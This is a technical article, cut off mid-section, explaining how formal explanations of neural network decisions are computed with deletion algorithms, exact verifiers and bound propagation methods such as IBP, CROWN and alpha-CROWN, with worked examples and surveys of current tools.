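# Computing Formal Explanations of Neural Networks with Incomplete Verifiers and Bound Propagation

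## What a formal explanation is and why it takes many verifier calls

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features whose actual values provably guarantee that decision, however the other features vary within a stated range. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give the example of a network that outputs "flu" for a 40-year-old patient of 70 kg who sneezes and has a headache. If the network outputs "flu" for every patient with those two symptoms, whatever their age and weight, then {sneeze, headache} is an explanation. In an image classifier the features are usually pixels, and in a text classifier they are words. Researchers also call formal explanations abductive explanations, sufficient reasons or robust explanations.

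Formal explanations come with a proof, unlike those from better-known tools. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and Anchors searches for features that preserve the decision in nearly all of a set of sampled variations. Neither examines every variation. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) tested Anchors' explanations of a fully connected network on short film reviews. Their average precision was 99.6%, meaning that the decision almost always stayed the same under the sampled changes, but only 12.5% of the explanations held for every point in a bounded region around the left-out words. The paper adds that Anchors was never meant to provide such guarantees.

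A guarantee requires a verifier, a program that takes a network and a range of inputs and tries to prove that the decision is the same across the whole range. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the range that receives a different decision. An incomplete verifier is usually faster and its proofs are just as sound, but it may return "unknown". The standard procedure calls the verifier once per feature, so a 28 × 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit takes 784 calls, and each call involves solving a hard problem.

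### The question put to the verifier

A classifier f takes an input x with d features and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score, c, is the decision. For any altered input x′, the margin is the score of c minus the highest competing score:

m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max f_i(x′), with the maximum over all classes i other than c

The decision holds at x′ as long as m(x′) is positive. Now choose a set S of features to fix and free all the others, letting each freed feature move by at most a radius ε from its actual value. The inputs that this allows form the freed range:

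R(S) = { x′ : x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every j outside S }

The sufficiency query is whether m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in R(S). If so, S is an explanation. The freed features may all change at once and in any combination, so testing them one at a time is not enough. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, formulate this query as a robustness query over a chosen subset of features. The verifier returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

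Some explanations are useless. The set of all features always qualifies as an explanation, because R(S) then contains only x. The empty set also qualifies whenever no change of size ε to the whole input alters the decision. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) treats that outcome as a sign that the radius is too small to reveal anything.

A useful explanation contains no unnecessary features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines an explanation as minimal if no single feature can be dropped from it without breaking the guarantee. Checking single features is enough because the query is monotonic: freeing another feature enlarges the range, which cannot raise the lowest margin over it. If dropping feature 7 alone breaks the guarantee, dropping it together with others does too. An explanation is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but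 one input can have many minimal explanations of different sizes, so a minimal explanation is not always minimum.

The meaning of "optimal" varies between papers. Wu and colleagues use it for minimal explanations, whereas La Malfa and colleagues use it for those with the lowest total cost, which are minimum explanations when every word has the same cost.

### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to find a minimal explanation is to start from the trivial one and shrink it.

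1. Put every feature in S, so that all are fixed.
2. Take the next feature i in some chosen order, and ask the verifier whether S without i is still sufficient.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, remove i from S and leave it free from then on. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep i in S.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return S.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that this procedure is old. Operations researchers were using it by 1991 to find which constraints make a linear program unsolvable.

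For example, suppose a linear classifier with three features and two classes has a margin of 0.5 at the actual input, and that freeing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower the margin by up to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, respectively. Because the model is linear, these reductions add up.

| Order | Feature tested | Lowest margin if it is freed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | free |
| | 2 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | stays fixed |
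| | 3 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | stays fixed |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | free |
| | 3 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | free |
| | 1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | stays fixed |

The first order yields {2, 3} and the second yields {1}. Both are minimal, because dropping feature 2 or feature 3 from {2, 3} takes the lowest margin to −0.1, and dropping feature 1 from {1} takes it to −0.3. Only {1} is minimum. Feature 1 has the largest influence on the score but is absent from {2, 3}, so a feature missing from an explanation isn't necessarily unimportant. That explanation is sufficient without the feature, but another minimal set may well include it.

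One pass is enough. Features that stayed fixed don't need to be retested, even though S has changed since they were tested, because S only shrinks. Suppose feature i stayed fixed because the verifier found a counterexample in which i and some already free features had changed. Those features are still free at the end of the run, perhaps along with others, so freeing i would still allow the same counterexample.

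This argument requires knowing that a counterexample exists, and hence a complete verifier. Wu and colleagues prove that the result is an explanation whenever the verifier's proofs are sound, and that it is minimal if the verifier is also complete. A complete verifier also provides, for each feature left in S, a concrete input showing how the decision could change.

Finding a minimum explanation is a different task, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives an algorithm for it based on hitting sets. Each counterexample changes certain features, and every explanation must fix at least one of them to rule that counterexample out. The algorithm collects these groups of features, finds the smallest set that contains a member of each group, and checks that set with the verifier. The search ends when the verifier proves that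 the set is an explanation. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, the algorithm adds another group and repeats.

In the three-feature example, the first counterexample might move features 1 and 2, which together can lower the margin by 0.6. The smallest sets that contain a feature from this group are {1} and {2}. If the algorithm tries fixing only feature 2, the verifier finds a counterexample that moves features 1 and 3. Only feature 1 is in both groups, and in the next query the verifier proves that fixing it is sufficient.

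This is easy with three features, but in general the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The problem is hard for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP, because one has to find a set of features that preserves the decision under all settings of the remaining features. In practice, minimum explanations are often only slightly smaller than minimal ones. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, Ignatiev and his co-authors found minimal explanations with 8.62 features on average, in 0.32 seconds each. The minimum ones averaged 7.89 features and took 5.14 seconds. On three other datasets, their program failed to find minimum explanations for all the samples within half an hour. Most later work on neural networks has used minimal explanations instead.

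### From unrestricted ranges to a radius

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the field to 2018 and 2019. By then, Shih, Choi and Darwiche had compiled Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams from which they could read off explanations, but the diagrams could grow exponentially large and the method did not carry over to neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues (AAAI 2019) instead encoded the network as a set of constraints and used a general-purpose solver to answer each query as it came up.

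Their definition had no radius, so a freed feature could take any value in its domain. An explanation therefore guaranteed that every input with the same values for the fixed features got the same class, however unusual its other values were. The networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, a minimal explanation generally took a fraction of a second to compute. For networks that told images of two digits apart, the better of two kinds of solver took about 53 seconds on average to find one minimal explanation, and the other found none within an hour. The explanations contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average, or about 500.

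La Malfa and colleagues noted that explanations can grow to include every input feature when the inputs are continuous and numerous, because it is hard and often impossible to guarantee a decision over the entire input space. They studied text, where each word enters the network as a vector of numbers. They therefore limited how far the vector of a word left out of the explanation could move, using either a radius or a box around the k most similar words. Even with a modest radius of ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole review.

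Wu and colleagues applied the bounded version to images in their system VeriX, which runs the deletion algorithm with one verifier call per pixel and uses an ordering heuristic to keep the explanations small. Huang and Marques-Silva then stated the general connection between explanations and robustness. When changes to the input are limited to a radius, each step of the deletion algorithm is a local robustness query, the standard problem of proving that small changes to an input do not change the decision. Any robustness tool can therefore be used if it is sound and complete and can hold chosen features fixed. The last condition is easy to meet, because a tool that accepts a separate interval for each input can fix a feature by giving it an interval of zero width.

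Their test used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 hidden units, whereas earlier formal explanations had only covered networks with a few tens. Because these networks have only five inputs, each explanation took five verifier calls, so the experiment shows progress on the difficulty of a single call more than on the number of calls.

The radius makes explanations less general. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Without a radius, the only explanation is the full set of three features, since letting any one of them take any value can change the output. If no feature may move by more than 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ then never exceeds 4. The explanation {1} is shorter, but it doesn't cover inputs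 outside the radius, such as (1, 1, 9), where x₁ has the same value and the output is 0.

An explanation for one radius is also an explanation for every smaller radius, though it may no longer be minimal. It may not be an explanation for a larger radius. In the linear example, halving ε shrinks the three reductions to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is below 0.5, so the empty set is an explanation. Doubling ε raises the reductions to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so feature 1 and one of the other two must stay fixed.

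Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on an image of a zero. The set of pixels that could be freed grew steadily as they lowered the radius ε from 100% of the pixel range to 5%, and at 1% it included every pixel. They give no rule for choosing ε and leave it to the user, who can view the explanations for several values side by side. A claim that some pixels "explain" a decision is therefore incomplete without the radius, and comparing the sizes of explanations computed with different radii means little.

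### How exact solvers answer a query

Nearly all of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs y = max(0, z). The weighted sums are linear and easy to handle. The difficulty comes from the kink at z = 0, where the output switches between 0 and z.

An exact solver looks for a counterexample: an input in the freed range for which some competing class scores at least as high as c. If the solver establishes that none exists, the decision holds throughout the range. One way to set this up is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take any real value and others only whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an encoding that later work on explanations has taken over. A preliminary calculation supplies bounds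 l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the range. If u ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the unit is stable and a plain linear equation describes it. Otherwise it is unstable, and the encoding adds one binary variable a, which is 0 or 1, with four inequalities:

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which with the first gives y = z. When a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, which with the second gives y = 0. The inequalities thus reproduce the ReLU exactly, and the value of a indicates which side of the kink the unit is on.

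The solver begins by letting each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that computers can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. If it has one, the solver may have to pick a binary variable, set it to 0 and then to 1, and repeat the process for each case.

The encoding is practical for computing explanations because the network's constraints stay the same throughout the deletion algorithm and the input is a list of equations, one per feature. Gomes and colleagues describe testing a feature as removing its equation and running the solver again.

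The time a query takes depends largely on the number of unstable units, and the radius helps most by keeping that number down. In one experiment on a digit classifier trained for robustness, Tjeng and colleagues computed l and u over the entire input space and imposed the radius only afterwards. The average solving time per image rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds, and the average number of linear programs in the search rose from about 2 to 650. For the same reason, later queries in a run of the deletion algorithm tend to be harder. Each freed feature widens the range, which can add unstable units but cannot remove any.

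The other family of exact methods uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. The naive approach splits each ReLU into two cases, active and inactive, which can produce 2ⁿ combinations for n units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays this splitting. Its solver gives each unit separate variables for z and y, which may temporarily violate y = max(0, z). It repairs the violations one by one with steps of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs fail to settle it. In the paper's experiments, the solver could ignore many of the units, which made the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks tractable. Marabou, the verifier used in VeriX and in Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments, is also SMT-based.

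Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts the search for a counterexample among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) established that the problem is already NP-hard with a single layer and simple specifications. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extended the hardness result to networks with only ReLU activations and closed a gap in an earlier argument that the problem belongs to NP. The solvers in use need exponential time in the worst case, although NP-completeness does not prove that every possible method must. De Palma and colleagues report that verifiers often show this exponential behaviour in practice.

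Users respond by setting a time limit, which makes a complete verifier incomplete. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per call. If every call for a 784-pixel image ran to that limit, one explanation would take 65 hours, but their explanations for such images took about three minutes on average because most calls ended far sooner. Each query also depends on the answers to all the earlier ones, which determine which features are already free, so one cannot simply run the 784 queries in parallel.

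## Answering a query with propagated bounds

An exact solver answers the sufficiency query by searching for a counterexample. Bound propagation instead passes a description of the whole freed range through the network, layer by layer, to compute a lower bound on the margin over that range. If the bound is positive, the decision holds for every setting of the freed features. If it is zero or negative, the answer is "unknown", because the margin may really drop that low or the bound may be loose. De Palma and colleagues describe this calculation as a component of a verifier, which takes a positive bound as proof that the decision holds.

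The calculation starts from one interval per feature, which is [xⱼ − ε, xⱼ + ε] for a freed feature and the single point xⱼ for a fixed one. The deletion algorithm keeps a feature fixed when the answer is "unknown", so loose bounds can leave features in the explanation that the algorithm would have freed with an exact solver.

A network with four ReLU units is enough to show the differences between the main methods. It has three features, the actual input is (0, 0, 0), the radius is 1, and the margin is

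m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − ReLU(x₁ + 2) + ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃) + 0.75

The two copies of ReLU(x₃) are separate units that compute the same function. Within the radius, the inputs of the first two units never fall below zero, so these units output x₁ + x₂ + 2 and x₁ + 2. The last two units cancel. The true margin is therefore x₂ + 0.75, which equals 0.75 at the actual input. Only feature 2 can change the decision, since the margin is −0.25 at x₂ = −1. An exact verifier frees features 1 and 3 and returns the explanation {2}.

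### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives every unit a lower and an upper bound and computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the rules in terms of the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each interval. For a layer that computes Wy + v from the previous layer's outputs y, where W is a matrix of weights and v a vector of constants, they are:

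μ = (l + u)/2,  r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + v,  r′ = |W|r

l′ = μ′ − r′,  u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A weight's sign affects the midpoint of the output interval but not its width. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so an input in [l, u] gives an output in [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the four-unit network, suppose the deletion algorithm first tests feature 1. Its interval becomes [−1, 1] and the other two features stay at 0. The inputs of the first two units both lie in [1, 3], and so do their outputs. The last two units output 0. The lowest margin consistent with these intervals takes the smallest value of the unit with a plus sign and the largest value of the unit with a minus sign:

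1 − 3 + 0 − 0 + 0.75 = −1.25

The answer is "unknown", although the true margin is 0.75 throughout this range. No single x₁ can make the first unit output 1 and the second output 3, since their outputs change together when only x₁ varies. An interval gives the range of a unit's output but not which feature changes it, so IBP must include this impossible combination.

Feature 1 stays fixed. For feature 2, the first unit ranges over [1, 3] and the second is exactly 2, so the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 + 0.75 = −0.25. This bound is exact because the margin does reach −0.25. For feature 3, each of the last two units ranges over [0, 1], and the bound is 2 − 2 + 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, although the true margin stays at 0.75. IBP therefore frees no features, and the explanation is the full set {1, 2, 3}.

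How loose IBP is in practice depends heavily on how the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be weak for arbitrary networks, so they include the bounds in the training objective and raise the radius slowly from zero, which lets the weights adapt until the intervals are tight. On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3, where pixels range from 0 to 1, this cut the share of test images without a proof of a correct and stable decision from 19.32% in earlier work to 8.05%. They measured that share with an exact solver, so the networks themselves improved, not just the bounds. Success with IBP on such a network is therefore weak evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

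### Linear bounds and CROWN

The query about feature 1 loses precision because constant bounds don't record how a unit's value depends on its input. Bounding each unit by a linear function of its input instead keeps the terms in x₁, so they can cancel later. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method built on this idea. DeepPoly, which another group published in 2019, is equivalent to CROWN, and both are classed as linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA).

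Stable ReLUs are already linear and need no approximation. An unstable ReLU, whose input z runs from a negative l to a positive u, lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it below the curve. CROWN uses these lines to work backwards from the margin to the input.

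1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output by one of its two lines. If the output has a positive weight, use the lower line. If the weight is negative, use the upper line, because subtracting something larger makes the margin smaller.
3. Replace each unit's input z by the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it, and collect the terms.
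4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only input features remain.

Every replacement can only lower the expression, so the end result is a linear function that lies below the margin over the whole freed range:

m(x′) ≥ w·x′ + b for every x′ in R(S)

The minimum of a linear function over independent intervals takes no search. Each freed feature moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the function, and each fixed feature stays where it is. The lower bound on the margin is therefore

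w·x + b − ε·Σ|wⱼ|, with the sum over the freed features only

If a feature cannot change by the full ε in one direction, for instance because a pixel is already black, the corresponding term uses the largest change possible in that direction.

Constructing the lines requires l and u for every unstable unit before the backward pass can start. Full CROWN computes these bounds with the same procedure, treating each hidden unit in turn as the output, starting with the earliest layers. CROWN-IBP, a faster variant, takes them from IBP and runs only the last backward pass. Its intervals are wider, so more units remain unstable and the lines are further from the curve.

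Consider feature 1 of the four-unit network again. The first two units have inputs in [1, 3], so they are stable and step 2 leaves them exact. Substituting gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2) − (x₁ + 2) + 0.75 = x₂ + 0.75

The x₁ terms cancel. With x₂ fixed at 0, CROWN's lower bound is 0.75, so the algorithm frees feature 1. When the algorithm then tests feature 2, with feature 1 still free, the same expression has a minimum of −0.25, so feature 2 stays fixed.

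Feature 3 is harder. Both copies of ReLU(x₃) now have inputs in [−1, 1] and are unstable. The copy with a plus sign gets the lower line αx₃, and the copy with a minus sign gets the upper line (x₃ + 1)/2. Together with the earlier terms this gives

m ≥ x₂ + αx₃ − (x₃ + 1)/2 + 0.75 = x₂ + (α − 0.5)x₃ + 0.25

CROWN uses a fixed rule that sets the slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here α is 1, the coefficient of x₃ is 0.5, and the lower bound is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. A slope of 0 would give the same bound. So feature 3 stays fixed, and the explanation is {2, 3}.

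Zhang and colleagues chose their rule because it minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. That area is αl²/2 to the left of zero plus (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so the rule always picks either α = 0 or α = 1. When l = −1 and u = 1, as here, every slope gives the same area, so the criterion does not favour any of them.

Fast-Lin, an older method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). In this example that slope is 0.5, which would free feature 3. But on Zhang and colleagues' two large test networks, the CROWN rule certified radii 21% and 26% larger than Fast-Lin did when every pixel could move by the same amount. A rule based only on l and u cannot be best in every case, because the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

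The same scheme works for other activation functions, as long as two straight lines enclose the curve over [l, u]. Zhang and colleagues derived such lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, which took about 20% more computing time than ReLU.

### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

Because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, one can try many values and keep the best. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this with gradients, and the method now goes by the name α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the problem for the lower bound as

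max over α of [ min over x′ in R(S) of w(α)·x′ + b(α) ]

The formula above gives the inner minimum. For the outer maximum, the program computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope outside the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint. It then repeats the whole CROWN calculation with the new slopes. This process may not find the best slopes, but every intermediate bound is sound, so a user can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

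For feature 3 of the example, the bound as a function of the slope α is 0.25 − |α − 0.5|. The optimisation starts from CROWN's slope of 1, where the bound is −0.25, and lowers α. At 0.7 the bound is 0.05, which is positive and so proves the query. The best slope, 0.5, removes x₃ from the expression and gives a bound of 0.25. α-CROWN therefore frees features 1 and 3, and the explanation is {2}, the same one an exact verifier finds.

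| Feature tested | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25, stays fixed | 0.75, free | 0.75, free | 0.75, free |
| 2 | −0.25, stays fixed | −0.25, stays fixed | −0.25, stays fixed | −0.25, stays fixed |
| 3 | −0.25, stays fixed | −0.25, stays fixed | 0.25, free | 0.75, free |
| Explanation | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} | {2} | {2} |

In the IBP column, feature 1 is fixed while the algorithm tests features 2 and 3. In the other columns it is free.

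α-CROWN matches the exact answer here, but its bound for feature 3 is 0.25 and the true lowest margin is 0.75. Had the constant in the network been 0.4 instead of 0.75, the best possible bound would have been −0.1 and feature 3 would have stayed fixed, even though the true margin would still have been positive at 0.4. The remaining gap comes from approximating each unit separately. At x₃ = 0, the lines allow one copy of ReLU(x₃) to output 0 and the other 0.5, which two identical units can never do. Branch and bound closes such gaps by treating positive and negative x₃ as separate cases.

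A linear program that describes each ReLU by the standard triangle, formed by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line, also gives a lowest margin of 0.25 on this query. The bounds match because, according to an earlier result cited in *Fast and Complete*, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound when both methods start from the same l and u for every unit.

In deeper networks, α-CROWN can even give tighter bounds than such a linear program. The linear program keeps each unit's l and u fixed and optimises only the final bound. In α-CROWN, the l and u of later layers come from backward passes with adjustable slopes, so a gradient step can tighten them along with the final bound. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a linear program built on CROWN's initial intervals gave much tighter bounds than CROWN, but optimising the slopes soon gave tighter bounds than that linear program. A new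 linear program built on the improved intervals was slightly tighter again. They report that computing their optimised bounds takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program.

LeCates and Wu found that the quality of the bounds depends on several implementation choices that the method's description leaves open. Their objective depends only on the final bound, so the optimiser may loosen a hidden unit's interval along the way, which can make more units unstable. Their program therefore stores the tightest interval found so far for each unit and never uses a wider one. It also optimises the lower and upper output bounds in separate runs, because their best slopes usually differ. A sufficiency query needs only the lower bound on the margin, so the upper-bound run can be skipped.

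### Bounding the margin and fixing features

One could also bound each class's score separately and check that the predicted class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. This check is sound, but it can fail even when the prediction never changes, because the predicted class's lowest score and another class's highest score may occur at different inputs.

Gomes and colleagues use the separate comparison in a worked example with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and two scores, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The input is (0.7, 0.2), and they let x₂ vary between 0.2 and 0.5. IBP puts the first score in [1.1, 1.7] and the second in [0.4, 1.0]. The intervals do not overlap, so x₂ can be left out of the explanation, but the gap is only 0.1. The difference between the scores is 2h₂, and h₂ lies in [0.2, 0.5], so the margin is at least 0.4, which is also its true minimum.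 The separate comparison gives a smaller gap because it counts the uncertainty in h₁ twice, even though h₁ adds the same amount to both scores and so has no effect on the decision.

Bounding the difference takes almost no extra work. The last layer is linear, so the score of class c minus the score of class i is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights. Gowal and colleagues merge this subtraction into the last layer for IBP, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same change for CROWN. With ten classes, the program bounds nine such differences and takes the smallest lower bound as its bound on the margin.

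Much of CROWN's advantage over IBP depends on this step. Suppose that in the four-unit network the predicted class has the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₃) + 0.75 and its competitor has ReLU(x₁ + 2) + ReLU(x₃). With feature 1 free, the first score is at least 1.75 and the second is at most 3. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives −1.25, the same result as IBP, because the x₁ terms are in separate expressions and cannot cancel.

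Fixing features tightens the bounds in two ways. First, only freed features contribute to the sum of |wⱼ| in the formula. Second, fewer hidden units are unstable, and for those that are, the two lines lie closer to the curve. In Gomes and colleagues' example, x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−0.5, 0.5] when both features cover their full domains, but over [−0.2, 0.5] when x₂ is fixed at 0.2. In the four-unit network, freeing all three features gives lower bounds of −3.25 with IBP and −1.25 with CROWN. Freeing only feature 1 raises these to −1.25 and 0.75.

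An incomplete verifier that fails to prove robustness for the whole image can therefore still prove many of the queries that arise in computing an explanation, especially the early ones. As the freed range grows, the constant b absorbs more approximation error, and the bound may fail even before the ε term is subtracted. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) describes the extreme case in which the linear bound is not positive even at the actual input, so it cannot justify freeing any feature, however small that feature's influence.

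IBP bounds never get worse when the range shrinks, but CROWN bounds can, because of CROWN's slope rule. For example, ReLU(z) − z is never negative. For z in [−1, 1], the rule gives slope 1, and the lower bound is z − z = 0. For the shorter interval [−1, 0.9], it gives slope 0, and the lower bound falls to −0.9. Optimising α fixes this case, since slope 1 is still available.

### Cost per query

IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. CROWN takes more, mainly because it computes intervals for the hidden units. For a network with m layers of n units each, Zhang and colleagues give the total time as O(m²n³), because the backward pass for the units of the k-th layer takes time proportional to kn³ and each layer needs one such pass. α-CROWN multiplies this time by the number of optimisation steps and also computes gradients at each step. LeCates and Wu used 20 steps in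 their experiments.

These running times are polynomial, and they depend far less on the difficulty of the query than an exact solver's do. On a single processor thread in 2018, CROWN took 3.57 seconds on average for a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 units. That time covered a search for the largest provable radius, which repeats the bound calculation many times. An explanation query has a fixed radius and needs the calculation only once, so the 784 queries for one image would take at most 3.57 seconds each, or about 47 minutes in total.

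The inputs of the first hidden layer need no backward pass, because IBP already gives exact intervals for them. A layer without unstable units needs none either, because its lines are exact whatever the precise values of l and u. In the other layers, Luna, the program by LeCates and Wu, makes backward passes only for the unstable units. Fixing features therefore saves time as well as tightening the bounds, because it leaves fewer units unstable.

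Propagating bounds consists almost entirely of multiplying large matrices, which is what graphics processors (GPUs) do best. It requires no search tree in which each step depends on the last. Queries on the same network differ only in their input intervals, so one GPU can process several together. Linear programs are much harder to run in parallel on GPUs, and Boumazouza and colleagues point out that exact solvers such as Marabou, which earlier explanation methods relied on, run only on CPUs.

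A GPU helps mainly on large networks. In LeCates and Wu's tests on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 44.88 seconds per problem on 40 CPU cores and 13.32 seconds with a GPU. The actual gain is larger, because the CPU average excludes problems on which either of the two programs compared timed out. On the small ACAS Xu networks, the CPU was faster, taking 1.41 seconds against the GPU's 3.94. Memory can also be a constraint, since bounding all 32,768 units of one layer in terms of another layer of the same size takes about a billion coefficients, or 4.3 gigabytes at the usual precision.

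### Current tools

The most widely used implementation is auto_LiRPA, a library for networks written in PyTorch. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* so that users would not have to derive bounds by hand for each new architecture. The user defines the network as usual, and the library computes the bounds from the graph of its operations, much as PyTorch computes gradients. The library handles networks with branches and skip connections, and the paper applies it to DenseNet, ResNeXt and Transformer models. Any input that does not vary enters as a constant, so fixing a feature requires no new code.

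Users of auto_LiRPA select the method by name. The choices include IBP, CROWN-IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and a forward mode, which works forward through the network and expresses each layer's bounds in terms of the input, instead of substituting backwards from the output. The matrix argument C adds a final linear layer that turns scores into margins, which gives the direct comparison between classes described above. Without C, users get bounds on the separate scores. An official auto_LiRPA demonstration computes bounds for an 18-layer ResNet on small colour photographs.

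α,β-CROWN is a verifier built on auto_LiRPA that adds branch and bound, so it can continue where a single bound calculation ends in "unknown". According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, it won the international verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. Their own technique for speeding up proofs is now part of it. MATLAB has had an interface to the verifier since release R2026a, which MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates.

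The aircraft maker Airbus publishes DECOMON, a library for networks written in Keras, an alternative framework to PyTorch. Airbus' *Decomon* describes how the library automatically derives upper and lower bounds as linear functions of the varying input, with a particular focus on tightening the forward mode. ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, gave a training session on a newer version for Keras 3. This version computes backward bounds and lets users choose whether to obtain the hidden units' intervals from IBP, a forward pass, a hybrid of the two, or repeated backward passes as in full CROWN.

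Luna, from 2026, is the first implementation of α-CROWN in C++, so verifiers written in C++, such as Marabou, can call it without starting Python. It also has a Python interface and reads networks in the common exchange format ONNX. It supports fewer operations than auto_LiRPA: fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU, sigmoid (with CROWN but without slope optimisation) and a few others. These were enough for 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets of VNN-COMP 2025. On those 11 sets, with both programs limited to CPUs, LeCates and Wu found Luna's bounds tighter than auto_LiRPA's on five, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. With a GPU, Luna was generally two to three times as fast.

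Such timings are only a rough guide to how long an explanation takes to compute. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen et al., 2025) defines a competition problem as one network, one property and one time limit, so a program may have to start up and load the network for every query. Computing an explanation takes hundreds of queries about the same network, and a program that stays in memory starts up only once. Part of Luna's lead on small networks comes from its shorter start-up time, so the lead would shrink in that setting.

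Luna computes the bounds in all these proofs with floating-point arithmetic, as other leading verifiers do, and LeCates and Wu state that its guarantees hold only up to rounding error. This hardly matters when the lower bound on the margin is 0.25. When the bound is a few billionths above zero, rounding alone could make it positive, so it is safer to keep that feature fixed.

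## Using bounds together with exact solvers

When a bound calculation returns "unknown", the deletion algorithm can keep the feature fixed and risk leaving an unnecessary feature in the explanation, or it can pass the query to an exact solver. Sending the solver only these unresolved queries keeps the explanation minimal and takes fewer solver calls than sending every query. The bounds can also make the remaining queries easier to solve, because they show which units are stable and which parts of the network hardly affect the query.

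### Trying interval bounds before the solver

Gomes and colleagues combine IBP with a mixed-integer solver. They set no radius, so a freed feature may take any value in its domain. The solver computes tight bounds for every unit over the whole input space once per network, right after training. The program then tests each feature.

1. Run IBP with the tested feature and all previously freed ones ranging over their domains, and the rest at their actual values.
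2. If the predicted class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, free the feature without calling the solver.
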